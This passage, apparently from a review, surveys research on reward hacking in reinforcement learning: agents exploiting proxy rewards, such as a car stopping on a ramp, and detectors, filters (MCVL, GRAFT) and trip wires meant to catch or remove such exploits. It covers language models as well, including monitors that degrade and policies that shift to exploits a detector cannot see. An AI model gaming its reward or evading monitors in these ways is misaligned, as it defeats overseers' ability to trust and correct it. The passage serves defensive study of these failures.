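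In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. The researchers assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks used more than that. This is a failure only if the patient cares more about cost than risk.

### The car that refused to merge

In the study's clearest exploit, the agent controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The intended objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down.

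Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 cars have to cover 600 metres. If the car merges, all 20 average 10 metres per second and take 60 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 average 12 metres per second and take 50 seconds. The average speed, counting the stopped car as zero, rises from 10 to 11.4 metres per second. But if the stopped car waits for five minutes, the average commute rises to 62.5 seconds, and it keeps rising as the car waits longer.

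An alarm on returns would probably not flag a 14% rise in the proxy, because it looks like a modest success. In another test, Pan and colleagues let the agent choose its acceleration more precisely, and the proxy return stayed about the same while the intended return fell. More testing for infections, which gives the COVID agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

These experiments support a link between capability and exploits. The researchers acknowledge that bigger networks aren't always more capable, so they also varied training time, precision and the quality of the agent's information.

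The sudden shifts appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so they don't show that one agent changes abruptly during training. They matter most to an engineer who retrains a safe controller with a larger network. The earlier results may show no sign of a problem, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from them is not enough.

Checking in advance whether the proxy and the intended reward rise together wouldn't reliably show whether an agent will exploit the proxy either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most of their cases, including some where the agent later exploited the proxy. The correlation was negative only in the merging task that used speed in place of commute time.

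*SimHack* (2026), which draws on research into language models, aims to predict, before reinforcement learning starts, when detectable reward hacking will begin.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Because trends gave so little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. Given a trusted policy with acceptable but suboptimal performance, the detector must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. It evaluates a finished policy rather than a single episode, so it resembles an inspection before deployment.

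The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, because these had performed reasonably well without exploiting the proxy. For the merging task with the speed proxy, the trusted network had one hidden layer of four units.

The researchers' detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals, every ten steps in traffic and every step in the COVID simulation. At each pause they calculate how likely the unknown policy is to take each action, and how likely the trusted policy would be to take it in the same situation. One measure of the gap is the Hellinger distance, which for a choice among a few actions is:

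distance = ½ × sum over actions of (√P − √Q)²

Here P is the unknown policy's probability for an action and Q is the trusted policy's. Suppose on one day of the outbreak the trusted policy has a 10% chance of tightening the rules, an 80% chance of keeping them and a 10% chance of loosening them. The unknown policy has an 80% chance of tightening them, a 10% chance of keeping them and a 10% chance of loosening them. The distance between the policies is 0.33, where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means the policies have no action in common.

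Pan and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each policy from an equal mixture of the two. They summarised each run by either the average distance or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest). If a policy differs from the trusted one by 0.8 on ten days out of 200 and matches it on the rest, the average distance is only 0.04 but the range is 0.8.

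The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
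| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The range worked best in the COVID simulation, perhaps because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one mainly when they tightened the rules early. But it did about as well as guessing when the proxy measured speed only near the merge, so an engineer facing an unknown exploit wouldn't know which detector to choose.

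The two averages did little better than guessing when the proxy used speed instead of commute time, the error that led the car to park. A person watching the traffic would notice the parked car almost immediately, but these detectors compare accelerations one moment at a time and don't measure whether the car arrives.

### Small numbers and helpful labels

Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They give each detector's highest score across all thresholds.

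Some of these scores are no better than a program would get by flagging every policy. In the merging task with wrong weights, all three detectors have a best F-1 score of 0.824. Seven of the ten policies were problematic, so flagging all ten would give a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and the same F-1 score. The range detector also does no better than flagging every policy in the bottleneck task (0.857) or when the proxy measures speed only near the merge (0.720).

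One of the stronger results comes from the COVID task, where the range detector's best score was 0.923, compared with 0.632 for flagging every policy. But the task had only 13 policies, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the labels, whereas a real inspector would have to set it beforehand.

One of the three researchers labelled the policies by each policy's average intended return over 5 to 32 runs. The intended reward was known exactly, so this was less subjective than judging by eye. However, the researchers dropped any policy whose label was ambiguous, which made the task easier. Of the 74 remaining policies, 38 were problematic, probably a far larger share than an inspector would normally face.

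The detectors also had no influence on training, so Polynomaly doesn't test whether they still work when a policy is optimised against them. Pan and colleagues warn that a detector will have to withstand this optimisation if developers train a policy to avoid its flags.

### Six detectors working together

In a larger study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested whether detectors could recognise exploits in individual episodes. They collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games, grid worlds and simulated bodies such as the two-legged walker, and combined six detectors by weighted voting. On the episodes labelled by experts, the combination had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%.

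Those figures come from the July 2025 version. The researchers revised the paper in January 2026 and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, shifting the emphasis to testing the evaluator and adding language models.

One of the six is an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. It splits the data repeatedly at random, and an unusual item tends to end up on its own after only a few splits. Here it uses ten statistics of the reward signal, including the mean, the variance, the trend and the number of sudden jumps.

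This detector should work well for detecting a jammed sensor, whose reading jumps and then stays high. It's less clear whether it would flag a boat that hits three targets at regular intervals, because a good walking gait also produces rewards in a regular pattern.

The isolation forest flags episodes that score above the 90th percentile of the anomaly scores in its training data, so it flags about a tenth of that data however many exploits the data contains. It had a precision of 72.1% and a recall of 74.8% on reward tampering, the category of exploits it was meant to detect. A plain isolation forest, which the researchers used as a general baseline, had a precision of 70.1% and a recall of 64.5%.

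The table shows what each detector compares and the F-1 score of the other five without it. The full set scored 0.800.

| Detector | What it compares with normal training | Needs the intended reward? | F-1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Ratio of proxy to intended reward | Yes | 0.758 |
| Proxy optimisation | Correlation between proxy and intended reward | Yes | 0.759 |
| Objective misalignment | Sequences of three actions | No | 0.787 |
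| Exploitation patterns | Episode score | No | 0.789 |
| Reward tampering | Ten statistics of the reward signal | No | 0.792 |
| Wireheading | Access to the code that computes the reward | No | 0.796 |

The two most useful detectors require measurements of the intended reward. Designers who could measure it in every episode would often train on it instead. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a well-defined true objective. They don't report a score with both detectors removed, which would be the most relevant result for a robot whose intended objective nobody can measure.

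A detector that needs the intended reward can be useful. During development, for example, a laboratory might weigh every object that a robot arm picks up, which it would not do during ordinary work. But such a detector only moves the difficulty from writing the reward to measuring the outcome.

### What the experts counted as an exploit

Three experts in reinforcement learning labelled 2,156 of the episodes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but people can agree on a poor definition. A separate panel of three researchers and two practitioners had decided the true objective of each environment, and they chose energy efficiency for the simulated bodies.

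That choice makes the figures for walkers hard to interpret. The standard walker's reward barely penalises effort, so a robot that runs well but wastefully may count as an exploiter, even though an engineer who wanted a fast runner would call it a success.

The experts found exploits in 21.3% of all the episodes they labelled and in 16.2% of the labelled episodes from simulated bodies. The researchers had built three of the environments to provoke exploits, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how common exploits are elsewhere.

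Shihab and colleagues had no hand labels for the other 13,091 episodes, so they counted an episode as an exploit if at least three of their detectors flagged it. They recognise that this is circular and rightly don't use those episodes to calculate precision or recall.

Some details of the paper are inconsistent. It says in one place that the 2,156 labelled episodes contain no exploits, and in another that 21.3% of them do. It also reports ten random seeds for each combination of fifteen environments and five algorithms. That would make 750 training runs with about 20 episodes each, yet the paper says most exploits began between episodes 200 and 800. The researchers may have kept only a sample of each run, in which case it's hard to interpret their average detection delay of 12.3 episodes.

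In 24% of cases the exploit took hold suddenly, within 10 to 20 episodes. If the 12-episode delay is accurate, the robot may already have learned most of the behaviour before the flag arrives.

### The robot-control test

Shihab and colleagues also tried the method on three simulated applications: a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot that had to balance speed against precision. The robot became 78% faster and 43% less precise. Across the three applications, the detectors had a precision of 79.8% and a recall of 80.1%, similar to the earlier results.

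This result is encouraging, but a trade-off between speed and precision is an easy exploit to anticipate, and the designers already measured both. It resembles a factory robot that drops parts because it is rewarded only for the number it moves. The test therefore provides little evidence about finding faults that nobody thought to measure.

Outside the laboratory, the researchers expect "concept drift", where normal behaviour changes over time and the detector has to learn it again. They also expect costly false positives and agents that learn to evade the detector. They recommend detectors that adapt alongside the policy, and trials on live systems.

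Drift is a particular problem for a robot that is still learning, because its normal behaviour is supposed to change. Suppose a walker's early episodes all end in a fall, and the middle half of their scores lies between 80 and 120 points. That range is 40 points wide. The detector that checks episode scores flags any score more than three times that width above the top of the range, so anything over 240. A robot that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1,000. Unless someone updates the range, the detector will flag every episode in which the robot stays up.

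A continually updated range has the opposite problem, because the detector can miss an exploit that raises returns gradually. Suppose an exploit raises the average return from 10 to 40 over 300 episodes, or by 0.1 per episode, and the detector compares each return with the average of the previous 50. That average is only about 2.5 points below the current expected return. If returns ordinarily vary with a standard deviation of 3, the exploit won't stand out.

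### One flag in seven

When exploits are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false positives, even if it scores well. In a hypothetical run of 10,000 episodes, 1% contain an exploit. The detector has a recall of 82%, about the same as in the 2025 study, and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate episodes. The table compares this run with one where exploits are as common as in the experts' labels.

| | 1% exploits | 21.3% exploits |
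|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an exploit | 100 | 2,130 |
| Exploits flagged | 82 | 1,747 |
| Legitimate episodes | 9,900 | 7,870 |
| Legitimate episodes flagged | 495 | 394 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 82% |

When exploits make up 1% of the episodes, only about one flag in seven is correct. Legitimate episodes far outnumber exploits, so they produce most of the flags even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

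The 2025 ensemble wrongly flagged about 6% of legitimate episodes, slightly more than the 5% in this example. The 6% is calculated from the published precision, recall and share of exploits. If 1% of episodes were exploits, about one in eight of the ensemble's flags would be right.

Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold could raise their detector's precision to 85–90% but would lower its recall to 65–70%. At the midpoints of those ranges, if exploits made up 1% of episodes, only about one flag in five would be correct, and the detector would miss about a third of the exploits. For half the flags to be correct at the same 1% rate and a recall of 82%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.8%.

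The share of correct flags rises as an exploit spreads, so flags are least reliable at the beginning, when the exploit would be easiest to remove. If the robot skids in half its episodes, 94% of the flags are correct, but by then anyone who watches a few episodes will probably notice the skid.

### Ordinary scores and strange successes

Better statistics wouldn't catch every exploit, because some exploits don't produce unusual returns. The boat that circled the lagoon scored only about 20% more than human players on average. Assuming human scores follow a bell curve, Shihab and colleagues' rule for episode scores would flag the boat only if the standard deviation of human scores was below about 4% of the mean. People's scores in a racing game probably vary a good deal more than that.

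Monitoring behaviour would help detect the boat's exploit, but it would also flag legitimate new behaviour, such as the six-legged robot walking on its elbows. Any policy much better than the trusted one has to behave differently, so distance from the trusted policy increases for legitimate improvements as well as exploits.

With enough labelled examples, a detector might learn which differences matter. Training it on past exploits would teach it to recognise skids and jammed sensors, which could be useful to a company that trains similar robots every month. It would be less useful against an exploit unlike any in the training set.

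A detector that is usually wrong can still save a great deal of time if a person makes the final decision. In the invented run with 1% exploits, a person who checks 20 randomly chosen flagged episodes has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one real exploit, compared with 18% for 20 episodes chosen from the whole run. One clear example is often enough for an engineer to understand the fault and fix the reward.

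At present, detectors seem most useful for flagging unusual returns and behaviour for human review. Each false positive takes a reviewer a few minutes, whereas acting on flags automatically could discard the robot's best discoveries.

Human review works only if the reviewer recognises the exploit, and the people who rated the gripper in front of the camera did not. The 95% figure also assumes that the detector flags most examples of each exploit. If the 18 exploits it missed in the invented run were all of one kind, reviewing flags would never reveal that kind. An engineer should therefore look at some unflagged episodes too.

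### Trip wires

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", which are weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system and monitor. A well-behaved agent would not exploit them, so the designers stop the agent if it does. Amodei and colleagues presented trip wires as a way to reduce risk or diagnose a problem, not as a solution, and warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

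A trap may also need to give reward if it is to catch a robot that learns by trial and error. Suppose the designers add a false switch that appears to raise the speed reading. If pressing it gives no reward, the robot has no reason to press it more often than it would by accident. But a switch that does give reward is a real exploit, and the designers must make sure the robot doesn't learn from it.

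*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) suggests a simpler trip wire that deactivates the system when its score is much higher than expected. Like other alarms on returns, it can mistake a genuine breakthrough for an exploit. It makes more sense when the highest legitimate score is known.

Developers have built trip wires for language models. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses test instructions that tempt a model into known tricks, such as copying a title placeholder instead of writing a title. It measures the share of these instructions on which the model uses at least one trick. The results never affect the reward, so the model can't learn from them to avoid detection.

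A monitor may become less accurate even if it is kept out of training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes preliminary experiments on language models that used two monitors, a language model that judged outputs and a probe that looked for signs of deception in the network's internal activity. Training against either monitor sometimes made the other less accurate.

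Probes monitor a network's internal activity, which none of the robot studies used. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) finds the average difference in a language model's internal activity between cases with and without reward hacking, and checks new activity for the same difference. The paper reports that this makes hacking easy to monitor. Researchers could try the same method on a robot's policy network, which also has internal activity, but they would first need some examples of exploits.

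According to the paper, catching every case of reward hacking and keeping it out of training is extremely difficult, even with this tool. The method therefore applies the probe to the finished model and adjusts the model's internal activity only when the signal passes a threshold.

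## Experiments on keeping flagged experience out of learning

A filter that automatically discards flagged experience has less room for error than an alarm that a person reviews, because each false positive removes something the robot may have needed to learn. Opryshko and colleagues designed their filter, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), with this problem in mind. An unusual reward only triggers a check, and whether the filter keeps the experience depends on how the agent would behave after learning from it.

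### Two forecasts for one surprising step

MCVL works with value-based agents that learn from a replay buffer. It trains a model to predict rewards, using those the agent has already received. When the reward for a new step differs too much from the prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with that step in every batch and the other without it.

MCVL then runs both copies from the same starting positions and scores each run:

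score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × (predicted return from step n onwards)

The reward model predicts each reward r̂, and the agent's value network supplies the last term. Both networks stay frozen during scoring. The surprising reward therefore affects what one copy learns but doesn't enter either copy's score.

Suppose a simulated arm loses points for being far from a target, and its workspace contains a hidden button worth 50 points. In this invented example, an arm that goes to the target scores −5 over an episode, while one that goes to the button scores 40, which is −10 for neglecting the target plus 50 for the button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. But the reward model has no data on the button's reward, so it scores the copy of the agent that presses the button at −10 and the other copy at −5. MCVL discards the step because the button-pressing copy scores lower.

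An early version of MCVL trained only one copy and compared it with the current agent, but the copy sometimes scored higher just because it had trained for longer. When an agent exploited a fault twice in one episode, the filter could also miss the second time, because the buffer no longer held the steps leading up to it. MCVL therefore restarts the episode after every rejection.

### What the guarantee covers

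If each copy's score is within ε of its true return, the difference between the two scores is wrong by at most 2ε, so the filter never misjudges a step that changes the true return by more than 2ε.

Opryshko and colleagues also show what ε depends on. With an exact simulator and enough test runs:

ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × (largest reward error) + γⁿ × (largest value error)

In the grid experiments, γ was 0.95 and each test run lasted 30 steps, so the two multipliers are about 15.7 and 0.21. If the predicted reward is off by at most 0.02 and the predicted value by at most 1, ε is about 0.53. The filter would then reliably catch any step that lowers the agent's return by more than about 1.1 points.

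The reward error ε is the largest gap between the predicted and intended reward in any situation. If the reward model has already learned to predict a high reward for an exploit, ε is large and the guarantee is of little use. In practice, the comparison may be more accurate than the formula suggests, because the two copies' scores share many errors, which partly cancel.

The guarantee also applies to only one step at a time. Each admitted step may lower the true return by up to 2ε, and the proof doesn't rule out these losses adding up over thousands of steps.

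### Seven tasks with planted faults

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four small grid worlds and on three simulated bodies. They based the faults in *Ant* and *HalfCheetah* on real sensor failures, such as false accelerometer readings when a robot's feet hit the ground hard.

| Task | Intended objective | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| *Box Moving* | Move a box upwards by stepping on arrows | A cell at the bottom pays 5 points, but collecting them repeatedly moves the box down |
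| *Absent Supervisor* | Reach a goal without using a forbidden cell | The cell carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time |
| *Tomato Watering* | Water tomatoes as they dry out | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| *Rocks and Diamonds* | Deliver diamonds and not rocks | A switch makes each rock pay 10 points instead of costing 1 |
| *Reacher* | Move the tip of an arm to a target | Holding the tip in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 points |
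| *Ant* | Run forward on four legs | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays at least 4,000 extra points per step |
| *HalfCheetah* | Run forward on two legs | Running fast with the front tip low pays at least 230 extra points per step |

The researchers ran each task with 10 random seeds and measured true performance without the planted bonuses. They compared MCVL with the same learning algorithm without a filter and with an ideal agent trained on the true reward. The unfiltered agents exploited the faults, while MCVL performed about as well as the ideal agent in all seven tasks.

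MCVL did this while still letting the agent learn. On the three simulated bodies, a policy that stopped learning before the main training phase did much worse. In a version of *Box Moving* where collecting the 5 points didn't interfere with moving the box, MCVL rejected nothing and the agent learned the best policy. This is a useful test for false positives, though it covers only one kind of harmless surprise.

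The *Tomato Watering* result is less encouraging, because MCVL worked only when the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes, so that the scores didn't depend on what the agent saw. A physical robot with misleading camera images would need some other source of accurate information.

The checks are expensive. Each one in the grid worlds took 10,000 training updates, as many as the main training phase itself, plus 1,200 simulated steps. The simulated bodies needed relatively few checks, so the total slowdown was modest:

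| Task | Training time without MCVL | With MCVL | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reacher* | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 1.8 times |
| *Ant* | 68 minutes | 206 minutes | 3.0 times |
| *HalfCheetah* | 65 minutes | 272 minutes | 4.2 times |

For most simulated robots, this overhead would be reasonable if the filter worked reliably. Using the filter on a physical robot would be harder, because running the two copies would require a good simulator. MCVL also worked with a learned simulator in *Box Moving*, but that environment is much simpler than a robot's.

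### Simpler filters

Opryshko and colleagues also tried leaving out or changing parts of the method.

| Change | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step, not only surprising ones | *Box Moving* | About the same performance at a higher cost |
| Discard every surprising reward without a forecast | *Box Moving* | Lost useful experience and never reached the best performance |
| Replace rejected rewards with a large penalty | *Box Moving* | Less effective than discarding them |
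| Compare the policy before and after one update | *Box Moving* | Did not reliably prevent the exploit |
| Freeze the early reward model and admit everything | All seven | Matched the ideal agent in five |

The second row supports the method's main idea. Some surprising rewards were worth learning from, and a filter based only on the size of the surprise discarded them.

Penalising the agent for an exploit interferes with later checks. The penalised steps build up in the buffer, so both copies learn to avoid the exploit during the forecast. When the agent next finds the exploit, the forecasts no longer show clearly what learning from it would do.

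A single update is too little to check because it barely changes the agent's behaviour. By the time the behaviour does change, the reward model and value network already favour the exploit, so the check comes too late.

The last row weakens the case for MCVL the most. In that test, the agent kept learning, but from a frozen reward model's predictions instead of the rewards it received. This much simpler method matched the ideal agent's true performance in *Box Moving*, *Rocks and Diamonds* and all three simulated bodies.

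The frozen model failed badly in *Absent Supervisor*, where nine of its 10 runs did worse than the ideal agent's worst run. It also failed in *Tomato Watering*, but only MCVL had the accurate simulator there, so the comparison is unfair. On the simulated bodies, MCVL did only slightly better than the frozen model. In *HalfCheetah*, three of the frozen model's runs did worse than the ideal agent's worst run, compared with one of MCVL's. In *Ant*, the counts were three and two.

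The filter's clearest advantage therefore comes from one grid world. An engineer with a simulated robot might reasonably try freezing the reward model first, since that needs no forecasts. Freezing would be a poor choice for tasks where the early data doesn't cover the rewards that matter later, and Opryshko and colleagues expect MCVL to help most there.

A comparison with reward limits would also have been useful. Every legitimate reward in *Reacher* is zero or negative, so clipping rewards at zero would have removed almost all of the 50-point bonus. Clipping would have helped less in *HalfCheetah*, where legitimate running earns about 6 points per step at the speed at which the fault begins. A limit high enough to reward faster running would still leave the exploit some advantage.

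### Where the starting data comes from

MCVL needs some experience without exploits before it can detect one. In *Box Moving*, 300 training steps on such data were enough to protect all 10 runs, and some runs needed only 100. Without any such training, MCVL did no better than the unfiltered agent.

For the grid worlds, the researchers collected the starting data in a safe version of each task with the fault removed. A designer can make such a version only after finding the fault, and could then usually just fix the task. The simulated bodies are a better test because their starting data came from random movements in the faulty task itself. This worked because random movements almost never trigger those faults. It would be less safe with an exploit that is easy to find by accident, such as falling over in a way that counts as forward speed.

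Screening the starting data by its results may not be enough, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found with language models in *Countdown-Code*. They collected a stronger model's worked solutions to arithmetic puzzles and kept the 15,599 that passed an automatic test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed without solving the puzzle.

When the researchers trained models on these examples and then used reinforcement learning, several models that had previously learned the task without exploiting it began to exploit it. One did so on 96% of puzzles, but another model of similar size hardly did so at all. Nobody seems to have tested MCVL with a few exploits mixed into its starting data.

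The agent's surroundings can also change too much after the starting data was collected. Increasing the number of supervisors in *Absent Supervisor* from 1 to 10 changed only what the agent saw, but it made the reward predictions worse and the filter less consistent. Moving a robot to a laboratory with different lighting might have a similar effect.

### Exploits that surprise nobody

MCVL can miss an exploit that the reward model already scores highly. Opryshko and colleagues give CoastRunners as an example, because targets in the lagoon earn the same reward as targets hit during a proper race. Once the reward model has learned the reward for hitting a target, a copy of the agent that circles for ever can score higher than one that finishes the race, even if MCVL checks every step.

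MCVL would probably also accept experience from the seekers that surfed on boxes, because they earned only the usual reward. It seems best suited to rewards that are both false and unfamiliar, such as those from a broken sensor reading, so the researchers present it as a complement to better reward design, including potential-based shaping.

All seven faults were also known in advance, and the same group chose the faults and built the defence. The results show that the method can handle several kinds of false reward, but not how many unforeseen exploits it would stop.

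### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach limits how far the agent's behaviour can move from a policy that the designers already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a version of this in *Correlated Proxies*, which Opryshko and colleagues consider the closest practical alternative to MCVL. The agent maximises:

return − λ × (distance from the trusted policy)

The distance depends on how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Opryshko and colleagues, the method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also keeps the agent close to trusted behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues contrast MCVL with methods that need a trusted policy or assumptions about the kind of proxy.

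Choosing λ is difficult because a better policy also has to differ from the trusted one. Suppose a trusted policy earns 10, an excellent honest policy earns 15 at a distance of 2, and an exploit earns 40 at a distance of 6. The honest policy beats the trusted one only if 15 − 2λ is more than 10, so λ must be below 2.5. But it beats the exploit only if 15 − 2λ is more than 40 − 6λ, which requires λ above 6.25, so no value of λ makes the honest policy score highest.

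If the exploit's distance were 20 instead of 6, any λ between about 1.4 and 2.5 would work. The penalty is therefore most useful when exploits look much stranger than real improvements.

In their four grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues trained a trusted agent, an exploiting agent and an ideal agent for each of 10 seeds, then calculated whether any λ would rank the ideal agent first. They tried two measures of distance and two ways of adding randomness to the agents' choices. "Graded" means that an agent chose higher-valued actions more often, and "5% random" means that it chose at random 5% of the time and otherwise took the best action.

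| Randomness | Distance | *Box Moving* | *Absent Supervisor* | *Tomato Watering* | *Rocks and Diamonds* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | Root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Graded | KL divergence | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | Root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL divergence | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable λ existed in only 42 of the 160 cases (about 26%). Even that figure may be too optimistic, because λ could differ for each seed, whereas an engineer would have to choose a single value without knowing which policy was ideal.

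The test is rather narrow. It ranks three finished policies and doesn't train an agent with the penalty. Training might have found a fourth policy that was safe and fairly good. The trusted agent had learned only in the safe version of each task. A better trusted agent would leave less to improve, so a stronger penalty would do less harm.

MCVL needs no trusted policy, which Opryshko and colleagues count as an advantage. But it does need exploit-free data, and in this test the trusted policy came from the same kind of data. The practical advantage is that MCVL can use data from a robot that moves at random, even though random movement would be a poor standard of good behaviour.

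### Discounting uncertain rewards

A filter doesn't have to choose between keeping and discarding an experience. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the influence of rewards that seem unreliable. The agent has five value estimates for each action and three ratings of its reward, and it chooses actions by:

score = average value / (1 + λ × uncertainty)

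The uncertainty combines disagreement among the value estimates with disagreement among the ratings. With λ = 5, an action valued at 10 with an uncertainty of 2 scores 0.9. An action valued at 4 with an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 2, so the agent prefers the lower-valued but more certain action.

In a six-by-six grid with a trap that gave a false reward, an ordinary agent visited the trap 16 times per episode, while the discounting agent almost never did. In a larger grid, discounting cut trap visits by 93.6%. Reaching the goal there gave a reward of 10, but the discounting agent averaged only 1.23, so it may have avoided the traps without often reaching the goal.

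Singha simulated the three raters and had them disagree about the trap, so their ratings made it unusually easy to find. Without the ratings, the discounting agent still visited the trap four times per episode. Real raters may all make the same mistake, as they did about the gripper in front of the camera, and their ratings would then add no uncertainty.

Other results are weaker than they look. The discounting agent's true return in the small grid was −4.0, better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but still a loss. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the discounting agent's observed and true returns, but the average returns in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

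The method kept a simulated two-legged walker's return at about 110. Agents trained without it reached about 350, which Singha treats as a sign of exploitation. Under the standard reward, a walker earns about 1,000 by standing still for a full episode, so unless the task was different, the walkers in both groups probably fell over early.

The formula also favors uncertain actions when values are negative. An action valued at −10 with an uncertainty of 2 scores −0.9, while one valued at −4 with an uncertainty of 0.2 scores −2. The agent would choose the first action, even though it is both worse and less certain. Robot rewards are often negative, as in *Reacher*, so the formula would need fixing before being used on robots.

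### A detector with blind spots

The clearest evidence on what happens when a filter misses some exploits comes from language models. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately used detectors that caught some kinds of exploit and never caught others. Their largest reinforcement-learning experiment trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles.

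Before reinforcement learning, the model exploited the task on 4.7% of attempts. The researchers then trained it with a penalty for every exploit the detector caught. The model stopped using the penalized kind of exploit altogether, but it used another kind on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

A developer who relied on the detector would have seen no problem. Ward and colleagues checked which of the models trained with the older methods such a developer would choose, judging only by visible reward and flagged exploits. It was a penalised model that exploited the task on 28% of attempts.

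Discarding flagged attempts has the same weakness. In six simpler tasks with a much smaller language model, both discarding and penalising flagged attempts almost eliminated the exploits that the detector could catch, but left high rates of those it could not catch. This is probably the most direct test of quarantine with an imperfect detector.

The same reason applies to robots. Suppose a walker can skid in two ways, each earning 40 points against an average of 10, and a filter detects only the first. Discarding every episode with the first skid still leaves the second 30 points above average, so training keeps reinforcing it, even if the robot has no information about the filter.

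### Learning the exploit in a removable part

Ward and colleagues' alternative, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), lets the model learn the exploit but tries to control where in the network it does so. GRAFT adds two small sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to remove. Unflagged attempts train both sets, while flagged attempts train only the removable set, which the researchers delete after training.

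The detector never changes the reward, so an exploit earns the same reward whether or not it is caught. During training, the model exploited the arithmetic task on up to 38% of attempts. After the removal, the rate of exploits of all kinds was 1.6%, below the original 4.7%. The model also solved 79% of puzzles in a version without loopholes, up from 60% before training.

When the researchers trained both sets of neurons on every attempt and then removed one set, the model still exploited the task about 22% of the time. Deleting neurons was therefore not enough by itself, and sending flagged attempts to the removable set made a large difference.

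It is less certain why this also suppressed exploits the detector couldn't see. In the arithmetic task, the model was already earning high rewards from the detectable exploit, so it had little to gain from finding another. But in some of the simpler tasks, the model kept using undetected exploits throughout training, and removing the neurons suppressed those too. The removable neurons may have learned something general about exploiting the task, but Ward and colleagues say their evidence for this is limited.

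GRAFT failed in one of the simpler tasks when the researchers swapped which exploits the detector could catch, and the final model exploited the task about 60% of the time. It also failed in a harder version of a sorting task, where the model exploited every question during training and so never practised the honest answer. Models trained with GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty, perhaps because some useful learning went into the neurons that the researchers deleted.

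The researchers chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail elsewhere. Their detectors were also simple programs with fixed blind spots, and a detector with more varied mistakes might behave differently.

The method should be fairly easy to try on a robot's policy network. Ward and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used the same general idea with a small network in a five-by-five grid, but the method would need testing on a simulated body. The robot would keep performing the exploit throughout training, which is harmless in a simulator but could damage a real machine or injure someone nearby.

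### What "below 2%" counts

Developers of large language models already combine several of these defences. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two such models, states that the logged share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout reinforcement learning.

Much of the work happened before training. The developers removed leaked solutions from the practice tasks and used another agent to search for remaining loopholes. They fixed the loopholes it found and repeated the search until it found no more. Robot engineers could use the same approach to look for faults in a simulator.

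During training, a grading model compared groups of attempts at the same coding task. If it confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer, the developers set the attempt's reward to zero and counted it as a failure. They also audited attempts separately and used what they found to repair the tasks.

The 2% figure includes only the exploits that the grader confirmed. If the grader caught half of all exploits, the true rate would be 4%, and if it caught one in ten, the true rate would be 20%. Each update also used about 25,000 attempts, so even a 2% rate would mean about 500 exploits per update.

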